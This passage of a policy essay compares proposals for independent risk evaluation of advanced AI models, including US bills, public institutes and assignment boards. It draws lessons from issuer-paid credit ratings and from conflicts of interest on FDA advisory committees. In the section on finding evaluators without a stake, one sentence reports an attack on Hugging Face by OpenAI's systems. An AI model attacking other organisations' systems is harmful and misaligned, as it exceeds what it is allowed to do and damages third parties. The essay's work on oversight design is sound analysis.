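Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff had called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), but the bill he introduced on December 3 relies on IVOs for the evaluations, as the FRONTIER Act does. The bill's effect on the conflict of interest therefore depends on who hires the IVOs. If developers do, an official will make a binding decision based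 on an estimate that the developer helped to select.

The power to block a release also leaves open how much risk justifies using that power. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act's July version used nearly the same figures. Both bills specify how severe the harm must be, but neither gives a figure for how likely it must be. Two officials could agree that a model had a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year and still disagree about whether that was an imminent risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says the company's draft would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to prevent the release of a dangerous model.

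The best argument against a government evaluator is that it might have a stake too. An overseer is *captured* when it comes to serve the party it oversees, or the politicians who appoint it, rather than the public. A president who wants to beat China or keep the stock market rising gains from a lenient verdict. A president with a grudge against a company gains from a harsh one, and Mowshowitz's defenders of developer choice fear that leverage. CAISI's record is not reassuring. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) notes that CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements and calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. The administration reorganised CAISI, and industry sources told *The New York Times* that it had been sidelined.

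Supporters can reply that the law can restrain officials in ways it cannot easily restrain a company's judgment of its own product. Under the July FRONTIER Act, for example, a provisional order against a model would expire after 45 days, and a final order after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one, and the developer could then go to court.

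These protections guard against an official who blocks a safe model, but not against one who lets a dangerous model through, because then there would be no order to challenge. A law could address this by requiring the evaluators to publish their estimate before the Secretary decides, so that the public could see if the Secretary ignored a warning.

Delay is another weakness of the SAFE AI Act. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months. If companies keep releasing models about every two months, each would release about nine before then.

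### Public institutes and assigned evaluators

Emma Hatheway, a graduate student in technology policy at Columbia University, proposes a network of independent research institutes at universities or nonprofits. The institutes would have their own computing resources, test models before and after release, and publish their methods and results. Governments and philanthropists would pay for them, partly with money now spent on technology subsidies. None of the three federal bills takes this approach.

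The institutes would have no clients, so a developer could not reward a mild report with more work. Several institutes could also examine the same model without the company choosing among them. The proposal would change who produces the estimates, but the estimates would not be binding, so the developer could still ignore them.

The institutes would struggle to get access and staff. Hatheway herself writes that private companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. Testers without a relationship with the companies often cannot get full access to models. If the institutes had to ask for access, they would depend on developers much as METR does now. A law requiring developers to give them access could solve that. Independent funding is harder to secure, because a government can cut a budget after an unwelcome report,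 and some donors own shares in AI companies. Hatheway proposes mixing funding sources so that no one funder has too much influence. That would help if each grant also ran for several years.

An assignment board would be a smaller change. Developers would still pay private evaluators, but the board would decide which evaluator examined which model, and no developer could dismiss one for being strict. Researchers tested a version of this with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India. Companies could capture the board too, but they would gain less than from capturing an official who can approve a release, because the board would control only who does the evaluation. Choosing at random among qualified evaluators would reduce that control further.

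### How the proposals compare

A dash in the table marks a point that Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the bills leaves open.

| Proposal | Who picks the estimator | Who pays | Who can dismiss the estimator | Whether the estimate binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary certification (SB 813, Connecticut) | Developer, from an approved list | Developer | Developer, by switching or dropping out | No, but a certificate helps in court |
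| FRONTIER Act | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer | Developer, unless licensing rules forbid it | No, but the Secretary of Commerce can act on it |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer, which the developer picks | Developer, through its premium | Insurer; the developer can change insurers | Indirectly, if no insurer will offer cover |
| MONITOR Act | — | — | — | The government must approve each release |
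| SAFE AI Act | Government | Government, as employer | Government | The Secretary of Commerce can block a release |
| Public institutes | The institutes themselves | Government and donors | Funders | No |
| Assignment board | Board | Developer | Board | Depends on the law that creates it |

A law can provide the power to bind a developer without providing independence from the developer, and vice versa. The MONITOR Act would make the decision binding even if the developer had picked the evaluator. Public institutes would be independent of the developer but could only advise.

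### Finding people without a stake

All these proposals need evaluators who understand advanced AI and have no stake in the result, but few such people exist. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR, which took part in the investigation, replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit.

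Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese AI companies review each other's models. These companies have the expertise, but a rival benefits from judging a model harshly and from learning how it works, so this would replace one conflict of interest with another.

An independent body would have to recruit from the same small field as developers do, but it could exclude people case by case. Someone who had just left Anthropic could evaluate Google's models, and a specialist with a spouse at OpenAI could test another company's models for biological weapons risks. The body could also bring in outsiders, such as security contractors and government weapons scientists, for work that doesn't require knowing how models are trained. A developer could make the same exclusions, but it would have less reason to exclude someone whose ties made them lenient.

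## Whether hiring the judge softens the judgment: credit ratings

Under many of these proposals, a developer would still choose or pay whoever estimates its model's risk. AI evaluation is too new to show whether this lowers the estimates, but bond markets have used a similar arrangement for half a century. A company that sells a bond usually pays an agency to judge how likely the company is to repay, and researchers can later check which companies defaulted.

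A *credit rating* is a grade for how likely a borrower is to default and how much its lenders would then recover. The grades run from AAA down to D, for borrowers that have already defaulted. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, explain that many pension funds and money market funds may hold only bonds rated BBB− or higher, and that the amount of capital banks and insurers must set aside depends on a bond's rating. The line between BBB− and BB+ therefore works much like a risk limit, because a one-step difference can decide whether a fund may buy the bond.

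### From investor-pays to issuer-pays

John Moody published the first ratings of corporate securities in 1909, in a book that graded railroad bonds. The grades had no legal force, and public information explained most of them. In *The Value of Ratings*, Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2023) found that investors still demanded higher returns on bonds that Moody graded lower than market prices implied, which suggests that a published outside opinion can influence investors without being binding.

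Rating agencies at first charged the investors who read their ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging issuers, the organisations that sell the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. Becker and Milbourn note that the change coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying, which let subscribers pass ratings on to people who had not paid. Under this *issuer-pays model*, the issuer hires and pays the agency, and everyone else reads the rating for free. S&P's 2008 fees for corporate issuers were up to 0.0425% of the amount borrowed for most transactions, or up to about $212,000 on a $500 million bond.

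Issuers want high ratings because they can then borrow more cheaply. An agency wants the issuer's next fee, but its ratings are worth paying for only while investors believe them. Defenders of the issuer-pays model think the agency's interest in being believed usually outweighs its interest in the next fee.

### Why mortgage securities made shopping easy

*Rating shopping* means asking several raters for an opinion and using only the most favourable. It is difficult with ordinary American corporate bonds, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all of them whether or not the issuer pays. They can work from the company's public accounts, so they will publish a bad rating even if the issuer turns it down.

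Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks also sold huge amounts of *structured securities*, built from pools of mortgages and other debts. Suppose a bank pools two $100 loans, each with a 10% chance of paying back nothing. It sells one investor a senior claim on the first $100 the pool collects, and another investor a junior claim on the rest. The senior claim fails only if both loans default. The chance of that is 1% if the defaults are unrelated, but 10% if the loans always default together, perhaps because house prices fall everywhere at once. A new type of mortgage may have little history to show which assumption is closer to the truth, so honest raters' estimates can differ by a factor of ten.

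A *collateralised debt obligation* (CDO) applies the same idea to a large pool and divides the claims into layers called tranches. Its issuer could avoid an unwanted rating by withholding information about the pool. The banks also had free use of the agencies' rating software, so they often knew the probable result before they applied, according to *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009). If a bank and an agency could not agree, the bank could pay a small cancellation fee and try another agency.

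The agency typically collected its full fee only if it issued the rating. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) quotes Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's ratings business, acknowledging that "There is a lot of rating shopping that goes on." He added that the market did not know which agencies had looked at a deal without being hired to rate it.

### How honest ratings become inflated

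The economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed in a 2009 model that shopping for ratings can inflate them even if every agency reports what it believes. Agencies disagree more about a complex asset than a simple one. Wider disagreement moves the highest of several ratings further from the truth and gives the issuer more reason to collect several. The issuer profits as long as some investors take the published rating at face value.

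Complexity can have a large effect. With the bell curve used earlier for risk estimates, the lowest of three honest estimates typically understates the risk by a factor of 1.8 if the standard deviation is a factor of two, and by a factor of seven if it is a factor of ten, as in the earlier example. Published ratings can therefore become less accurate when assets become harder to judge, even if the raters are as honest as before.

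### When reputation fails to restrain a rater

Bolton and colleagues' 2012 model adds raters who may lie. A rater gets a private signal about whether an investment is good or bad, then offers the issuer a report. The issuer buys only favourable reports, so the rater earns nothing from an honest unfavourable one. If the rater calls a bad investment good and it defaults, investors discover the lie and ignore the rater from then on.

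A rater that has seen a bad signal gains from lying if:

fee > *e* × *p* × *R*

Here *e* is the probability that the signal is correct, *p* is the probability that a bad investment defaults, and *R* is the future profit the rater would lose if investors caught it being dishonest. If the signal is right 80% of the time and bad investments default 10% of the time, the expected penalty is 8% of *R*, so honesty is more profitable only if *R* is at least 12.5 times the fee.

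Reputation restrains rating agencies less during a boom, when bad investments default less often and trusting investors make a good rating more valuable. It also restrains them less when the issuer is large or brings repeat business. Adding a second agency can make matters worse by giving the issuer another chance at a good rating.

In this model, an agency that is paid in advance, whatever it concludes, has no reason to lie. But the issuer can still withhold an unfavourable report and publish a better one. Several AI proposals would ban fees that depend on the result. This would likewise reduce the pressure on an evaluator, but it wouldn't prevent a developer from shopping for a favourable evaluation.

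The model assumes that investors can tell after a default whether the rater lied or made an honest mistake, which strengthens reputation as a check on lying. Bolton and colleagues acknowledge that the two are often difficult to tell apart in practice.

### What happened when S&P began charging issuers

Moody's began charging issuers four years before S&P did, which created an unusually good test. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The comparison with Moody's rules out the possibility that S&P's ratings rose only because bonds had become safer.

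S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest, or $222,000 in 2010 dollars. Ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. One would expect this pattern if S&P was pleasing its new customers.

However, the comparison cannot show which agency was right before 1974; S&P might have been too harsh. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) re-examined the same change and found that issuer-paid agencies became better at predicting defaults than investor-paid ones. The issuer-paid agencies' more optimistic ratings also tended to go to companies that later earned higher profits. The paper's explanation is that issuers share more private information with an agency they have hired.

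Both accounts could be partly true. Better information should lower some ratings and raise others, unless companies mainly share good news or agencies had marked down companies they knew little about. The difference matters for AI because developers also control private information that improves an evaluator's work. If the benefit of hiring came from access to such information, a law could provide it by requiring developers to open their records to an evaluator they had not chosen.

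Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies but did not default less often, so better information is a less likely explanation for their ratings. The advantage was larger for companies with more reason to pressure the agency or manipulate the information they gave it. Investors seem to have noticed, because they paid less for these companies' bonds than would be expected from their ratings.

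### Upward adjustments before the 2008 crisis

Most CDO tranches issued before mid-2007 carried AAA ratings. Large losses began that year, and the agencies downgraded many of these AAA tranches in 2008 and 2009. Griffin and Tang examined how the tranches had earned their ratings, using one leading agency's data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007.

The agency's model calculated how much of each CDO could be rated AAA, and staff could then adjust its result. In the 2009 draft, Griffin and Tang report that 84% of these adjustments enlarged the AAA share, and that the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points. In the fifth of deals with the smallest AAA shares under the model, the model's share was 42.6%, but the agency allowed 69.4%. Where the model's share was already about 85%, the agency added almost nothing.

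The adjustments could have had innocent reasons, such as an experienced manager or insurance against losses, but the features Griffin and Tang tested did not explain them. Deals with larger adjustments later had worse downgrades. If staff had been correcting the model's mistakes, those deals should have performed no worse than the others.

The agency also departed from its own standard for AAA. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only its default standard for AA, the next grade down. Taking both departures into account, Griffin and Tang calculate that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating, three grades lower.

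The evidence that the ratings were too lenient is much stronger than the evidence that fees caused the leniency, because the data include no investor-paid agency for comparison. The direction of the adjustments is still suspicious. AI reviewers could reveal the same kind of bias by choosing a method in advance, recording its result before applying their own judgment, and publishing both estimates. Readers could then see whether judgment nearly always lowered the risk estimate.

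Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that tranches that both Moody's and S&P rated AAA defaulted more often than tranches with only one AAA rating, even though investors had paid extra for the second rating. If shopping alone explained the failure, the tranches with two AAA ratings should have been safer, because a single rating might mean that another agency had refused to give AAA. The finding fits better with agencies softening their own judgments to win business, which the article calls catering. It also weakens the case for relying on a second reviewer if the developer hires both.

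Discretion remained important after the crisis. Griffin and Nickerson's *Are CLO Collateral and Tranche Ratings Disconnected?* (2023) studied collateralised loan obligations, similar securities built from company loans. Between March and August 2020, S&P and Moody's downgraded about 25% of the underlying loans but only 2% of the tranches by value. Both agencies' models implied a considerably larger effect on the tranches. Changes that managers made to the pools explain some of the difference, but the agencies also made qualitative adjustments.

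### What a new competitor did to ratings

Politicians and regulators had long hoped that competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this by following the growth of a third agency, Fitch. Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry rose from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its growth varied by industry, so they could compare how Moody's and S&P behaved where competition increased a lot and where it increased less.

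The two older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch gained more market share. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step upgrade for roughly one company in five, or one in nine after more controls for differences between companies. The ratings also became less informative. By one estimate, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies rated investment grade when competition was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when competition was high.

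Shopping is an unlikely explanation, since Moody's and S&P rated nearly all these bonds anyway. Becker and Milbourn think competition made a good reputation less valuable (a lower *R* in the formula above) by reducing the profits an agency could later expect from it.

Their result is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined it in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. This gives reason to doubt that competition made ratings worse, but it is not evidence that competition makes issuer-paid raters stricter. Connecticut's IVOs would therefore need something other than competition to keep their standards high.

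### Reputation, shared errors and willing investors

The best evidence for the defenders is *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation* (Covitz and Harrison, 2004). An agency that wanted to please an issuer might delay a downgrade, and investors would then sell the bonds before the agency acted. Covitz and Harrison looked for this pattern in bond prices around the time of roughly 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P. They concluded that the agencies' concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest, which had no important influence on rating changes.

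The study covers ordinary bond issuers from 1997 to 2002. Their investors could check a rating against public accounts and market prices, so concern for reputation was more likely to restrain the rating agencies. The finding can therefore be right about corporate bonds but may not extend to CDOs, where outsiders had much less to check and a few banks brought most of the business.

Agencies can also argue that they were wrong about CDOs for the same reason as everyone else. S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress in October 2008 that S&P's historical data and assumptions had led it to significantly underestimate the severity of what happened. If all the agencies assumed that house prices would not fall nationwide, unpaid raters using the same data might have made the same mistake. This modeling error probably explains part of the losses, but it does not explain the adjustments to the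 model's results that Griffin and Tang found. Similarly, replacing an AI developer's chosen experts with neutral ones would not correct an error that both groups shared.

The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank that defends the issuer-pays model, points out that even in the crisis, mortgage securities and CDOs with higher ratings defaulted less often than those with lower ones. Such a ranking helps an investor choose between two bonds, but it would be the same if the rater had divided every risk by ten. A release decision depends on the level of the estimate. If a model's true risk were 0.5% and its evaluator reported 0.05%, the model would pass a limit of 0.1%.

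Changing who pays does not guarantee stricter ratings, since investors sometimes want lenient ones too. A fund that may hold only investment-grade bonds can earn more if a risky, high-interest bond gets a good rating. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, tended to upgrade bonds offering higher returns. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings leaned towards the interests of the investors paying for them, though less when the rated company had more sophisticated investors.

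The same could happen if AI developers' business customers paid for evaluations. A customer that had already built products on a model might not welcome a finding that the developer should withdraw it. The conflict of interest depends on whether the payer gains from a low risk estimate, and buyers can gain from one too, though less obviously than sellers.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

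AI models resemble CDOs more than corporate bonds. They are complex, much of the evidence about them is private, and experts disagree widely about how dangerous they are. The modest rise in S&P's corporate ratings after 1974 may therefore be a poor guide to how much an evaluator would favor the developer that chose it.

Both markets also have few buyers, and frontier AI has even fewer than credit ratings. In a sample of subprime mortgage securities that Bolton and colleagues cite, 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the deals, and in another sample, 11 accounted for 92% of the CDOs.

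AI developers may find it harder than bond issuers did to choose among evaluators after seeing their findings, at least when the developers name the evaluators in advance. OpenAI announced its four embedded assessors before most of their work was done, so people will notice if one never reports. Bond investors often did not know which agencies had reviewed a deal but were not hired to rate it.

Bond ratings can also be checked against later defaults, a test that AI evaluators do not face. In Becker and Milbourn's default data, about 1% of the 18,651 company ratings, or nearly 190, were followed by a default within three years. If five AI developers each posed an independent 0.5% yearly risk of catastrophe, the first catastrophe would come after about 40 years on average, so a lenient evaluator could work a whole career without a visible mistake.

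In the formula from Bolton and colleagues, if the signal is right 80% of the time and the chance of a visible failure is 10%, honesty pays only when the future profit at stake is at least 12.5 times the fee. Lowering that chance to 0.5% raises the threshold to 250 times the fee. Evaluators have other reasons to be honest, including conscience and fear of the catastrophe itself. But commercial reputation, the main defence of the issuer-pays model, would be a much weaker incentive for AI evaluators than it was for bond raters.

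More frequent feedback could restore some of that discipline. Other researchers have found that competition does help among stock analysts, whom Becker and Milbourn contrast with bond raters. Analysts make short-term predictions that soon prove right or wrong, and the investors who use their work pay for it indirectly. AI evaluators and developers could get similar feedback by publishing near-term predictions.

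Investors could also compare a bond's rating with its market price, as they apparently did with the companies in Mählmann's study. A developer's share price can't be used to check estimates of catastrophic risk in this way, because the price reflects expected profits and most of the harm would fall on other people.

Giving an estimate legal force changes the pressure on whoever makes it. Fazeli argues that rules tied to ratings encourage inflated ratings regardless of who pays the agency, because a good rating then grants permission as well as providing information. An IVO's certificate that protected a developer in court would create the same incentive.

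The evidence from bond ratings applies most directly to evaluators that developers choose and pay, such as the IVOs in the FRONTIER Act. METR and Transluce accept no fee from the developers they assess, so none of these studies covers evaluators in their position. Their dependence on future access could still influence them as a fee would. Guaranteeing that access for several years would help in the same way that payment in advance does in Bolton and colleagues' model, but the developer could still choose a lenient evaluator at the start.

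## Whether advisers' own ties change the verdict: drug advisory committees

An AI model's reviewers could have ties to its developer even if someone else chose them. They might own its shares, have consulted for it or hope to work there. Drug regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a new drug, appoints its own outside advisers, but many of them have worked for drug companies. Researchers have compared these ties with thousands of the advisers' votes.

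### How the FDA picks and screens its advisers

An *advisory committee* is a panel of outside experts, mostly doctors and researchers, whom the FDA consults on difficult decisions. The FDA appoints the members and can add consultants who vote at a single meeting. In the early 2000s, a typical panel had nine members and four voting consultants, according to *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006). The drug's maker usually presents its case, members of the public can speak, and the panel often votes on questions the FDA has written. A drug industry representative also takes part but cannot vote.

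The FDA may go against a committee's vote but seldom does. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021 and reports that the FDA's actions matched 88% of the votes. It also reports that the FDA convened committees less often over time. Because the FDA usually decides whether to convene a committee, it can avoid an unwelcome vote by not seeking advice.

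Before each meeting, advisers list their investments, jobs, patents, grants and consulting work on a form. The FDA can then exclude them, let them speak but not vote, or grant a *waiver* (permission to take part despite a conflict of interest). *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* describes the traditional test for a waiver. The interest must be too small to be likely to affect the adviser's integrity, and the FDA's need for the adviser must outweigh the conflict.

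Congress made waivers harder to get in 2007. The FDA could grant one only if the committee needed the person's essential expertise, and it had to publish the details before the meeting. The law also required the FDA to lower its waiver rate every year, so that the 2012 rate would be a quarter below the 2007 rate. Critics complained that the rules kept out the people who knew most and left seats empty. In 2012, Congress dropped both the limit on the waiver rate and the essential-expertise test, but kept the publication requirement.

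### What the voting records show

Lurie worked at Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA for more disclosure. He and his colleagues examined 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one adviser declared a financial conflict at 73% of them, but the FDA kept members out for this reason only about 1% of the time.

They then recounted the votes from 76 meetings on particular drugs, leaving out the advisers who had ties. No result changed from favourable to unfavourable or the other way round. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight. Much of this imbalance is arithmetic rather than a sign that advisers with ties leaned towards the drugs, because removing anyone from a unanimous vote for a drug shrinks the margin.

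Lurie and colleagues did find a weak link between advisers' ties and their individual votes. Advisers with any tie were about 10% more likely to vote for the drug than others at the same meeting. The link came from advisers with ties to the maker's competitors, who might have been expected to vote against the drug. Perhaps any tie to the industry reflects a friendlier attitude towards drugs. The FDA may also have screened out the worst ties to the maker. Only 11 meetings had both a split vote and an adviser with a tie to the maker, too few to detect a modest bias.

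*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) draws on much more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 advisers from 1997 to 2011. Pham-Kanter separated advisers whose only ties were to the drug's maker from those who also had ties to its competitors. The odds that an adviser in the first group voted for the drug were 1.49 times the odds for an adviser without ties. If an adviser without ties had a 50% chance of voting for the drug, an adviser in the first group would have about a 60% chance.

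The odds of voting in the maker's favor were 4.97 times as high for people who had served on advisory boards only for that maker, which would raise a 50% chance to 83%. Advisers with ties to both the maker and its competitors did not vote clearly differently from advisers without ties.

Both studies can be right, because a lean in individual votes seldom changes a committee's verdict. Suppose a committee has 13 voters, each equally likely to vote either way. If two of them instead have a 60% chance of voting for the drug, the committee will back it 54.5% of the time rather than 50%, so the lean changes the verdict at about one meeting in 22. Most committee votes are less close. If advisers without ties each had an 80% chance of voting for the drug, the same two leaning advisers would change the verdict less than once in 500 meetings.

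It is therefore unsurprising that Lurie and colleagues found no reversals at the 43 meetings where they could remove an adviser with a tie. Even with a true reversal rate of 7%, they would have had about a one in 20 chance of finding none. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a review of 18 studies, found mixed evidence on whether members' ties affect votes.

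None of this proves that money changed anyone's mind. Companies may invite specialists onto their boards because those specialists already like their drugs. That possibility matters when judging whether an adviser behaved badly, but it matters less when appointing a panel. Whatever the cause, if a tie predicts how someone will vote, a panel full of people with that tie will tend to vote that way.

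### The 2005 vote on painkillers

One FDA meeting showed how much advisers' ties can matter in a close vote. In September 2004, Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. The following February, the FDA asked 32 advisers whether Vioxx and two similar Pfizer drugs, Celebrex and Bextra, should be on the market. Ten of the advisers had received consulting fees from at least one of the drugs' makers. The *New York Times* published a recount that excluded those ten advisers' votes.

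| Drug | All 32 advisers (for–against) | The ten with ties | The other 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrex | 31–1 | 10–0 | 21–1 |
| Bextra | 17–13, two abstentions | 9–1 | 8–12, two abstentions |
| Vioxx | 17–15 | 9–1 | 8–14 |

Without the ten advisers who had ties, the committee would have rejected Bextra and Vioxx. Across the three drugs, those ten cast 93% of their votes in favour, compared with 56% for the others. Some of that gap may reflect their professions, since a specialist who treats arthritis may value a painkiller more than an expert in drug safety does. Lurie and colleagues' study did not include this meeting, partly because it took place after 2004. The FDA had also classified the meeting as a discussion of a general topic, so its rules requiring detailed disclosure of advisers' ties did not apply.

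The votes did not decide what happened to the drugs. In April 2005, the FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra despite the committee's advice, citing serious skin reactions as well as heart risks. Merck never brought Vioxx back. The FDA could correct for a doubtful verdict because it had its own scientists and the power to act on their judgment.

### Aducanumab and the power to ignore advice

Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, in March 2019 because early results suggested they would fail. With more data, one trial seemed to show that a high dose slowed patients' decline by 22%, while the other still showed no benefit. In November 2020, the FDA asked its advisers whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes.

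The FDA approved the drug seven months later through accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market if it changes something in the body that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Aducanumab cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain, and the FDA considered that enough. The agency had not asked the committee about this route. Three advisers resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the study that found the FDA usually follows its committees.

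The FDA's reasoning had some basis, since later drugs that clear amyloid modestly slowed decline. But a congressional investigation found in 2022 that the FDA's dealings with Biogen had been "rife with irregularities", including unusually close work with the company on the document it gave the committee. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024. Ties between the advisers and Biogen cannot explain the approval, because the advisers opposed it. The agency had grown close to the company, and it chose what to ask the advisers and how much weight to give their answer.

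Screening also excluded a prominent critic of the evidence for aducanumab. The neurologist David Knopman had to miss the meeting because he had worked on one of the trials. He was another of the three who resigned. A rule that excludes everyone with a tie to the company will sometimes exclude the people best able to find flaws in its evidence.

### Ties the screening misses

Committees also include a patient representative and a consumer representative, who often work with advocacy groups. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examines these groups' funding across 234 meetings from 2013 to 2022. (Kanter published the 2014 voting study as Pham-Kanter.) At 38% of meetings, at least one representative was active in a group that took money from drug companies. At 11% of meetings, the group had taken money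 from the maker of the drug under review.

The FDA treats such a tie as a matter of appearances, so the adviser does not have to step aside. It can grant a separate kind of waiver for these cases, which it does at 27% of meetings, but it has never published one. The section of the disclosure form that should reveal such ties is titled "Other Involvements" and takes up about 2% of the form.

Kanter and Mankowitz do not show that these ties changed any votes, and two representatives are a small part of a committee. Still, Congress's 2007 rules dealt mainly with advisers' own finances, while money that reaches advisers through an organisation has received much less scrutiny. Critics make a similar complaint about AI evaluators whose donors own shares in AI companies.

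### Choosing which results people see

Even a panel with no ties can reach the wrong verdict if it sees only the favourable results. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008), Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and his colleagues measured how far this can distort the evidence by comparing FDA records with journal publications for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. Companies had to give the FDA the results of all their trials when they sought approval for a drug, but could choose which ones to publish.

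The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and companies published 37 of those. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Companies left 22 of these unpublished, published 11 in a way that made them look positive, and reported only three as the FDA saw them. A doctor reading the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51%. The published results also made the drugs look 32% more effective on average than the full set of trial results did.

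The drugs worked better than a placebo even in the complete data, so selection exaggerated a real benefit. Most of the distortion came from leaving out trials, which readers could not detect because they did not know those trials existed.

The remedy was *trial registration*, in which researchers publicly list a trial and what it will measure before they enrol patients. Leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would refuse to publish trials not registered in advance. The 2007 law that limited waivers also required companies to register most later-stage drug trials and post their results, generally within a year of finishing.

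In a 2015 study of large, government-funded heart and lung trials, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found that 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 reported a significant benefit. Only two of the 25 published later did, when researchers had to declare their main measure in advance. Other things changed too. Standard care improved, for example, which made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit.

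Registration also needs enforcement. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in 2020 that researchers had posted results on time for only 41% of the trials the law covered, and that the government had not yet fined anyone for being late. But outsiders can at least count the registered trials with no results and ask about them.

### When the problem is whoever appoints the advisers

In June 2025, US Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., an anti-vaccine activist, removed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices and appointed replacements. The committee advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. Its advice influences insurance coverage and determines which vaccines a federal programme provides to children.

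Kennedy justified the removals by saying that conflicts of interest plagued the committee. Research led by Kanter and published in *JAMA* two months later found that about 5% of members had reported a conflict in 2024, down from 43% in 2000. An official can also use a rule meant to keep a panel independent as a pretext for replacing it.

The new members voted to weaken the recommendations for newborns' hepatitis B vaccines and for COVID-19 shots. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, and on March 16, 2026, federal judge Brian Murphy ruled that Kennedy had broken a law requiring such committees to be balanced. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that Murphy called the new members "distinctly unqualified". He blocked 13 of them from serving and set aside the committee's votes.

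The lawsuit undid the votes but left the country without a working committee; as of early October, the committee had not met since the ruling. Courts can require a balanced panel more easily than they can create one. The government appealed only the block on the appointees. At a hearing on October 6, the appeals court's chief judge, David Barron, said Murphy had not explained what justified the block. Defenders of Kennedy can argue that an elected government should be free to choose its advisers.

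Medical societies have published their own vaccine recommendations in the meantime, but say they cannot replace the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP). A charter issued in June 2026 narrowed ACIP's role in recommending vaccines, and the health department is accepting nominations for new members until December 31, according to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026).

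In 2025, under then-commissioner Marty Makary, the FDA began bypassing its advisory committees by holding "expert panels" on subjects such as antidepressants in pregnancy and hormone treatment for menopause. These panels did not vote, and the FDA chose the speakers without the usual screening and public disclosure of conflicts of interest. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists called the antidepressant panel "alarmingly unbalanced" because most of its speakers emphasised harms. After the menopause panel, whose speakers mostly favoured hormone treatment, the FDA moved to remove prominent warnings from those drugs. Many doctors supported that change on its merits, but a panel chosen this way was a poor test of whether it was justified.

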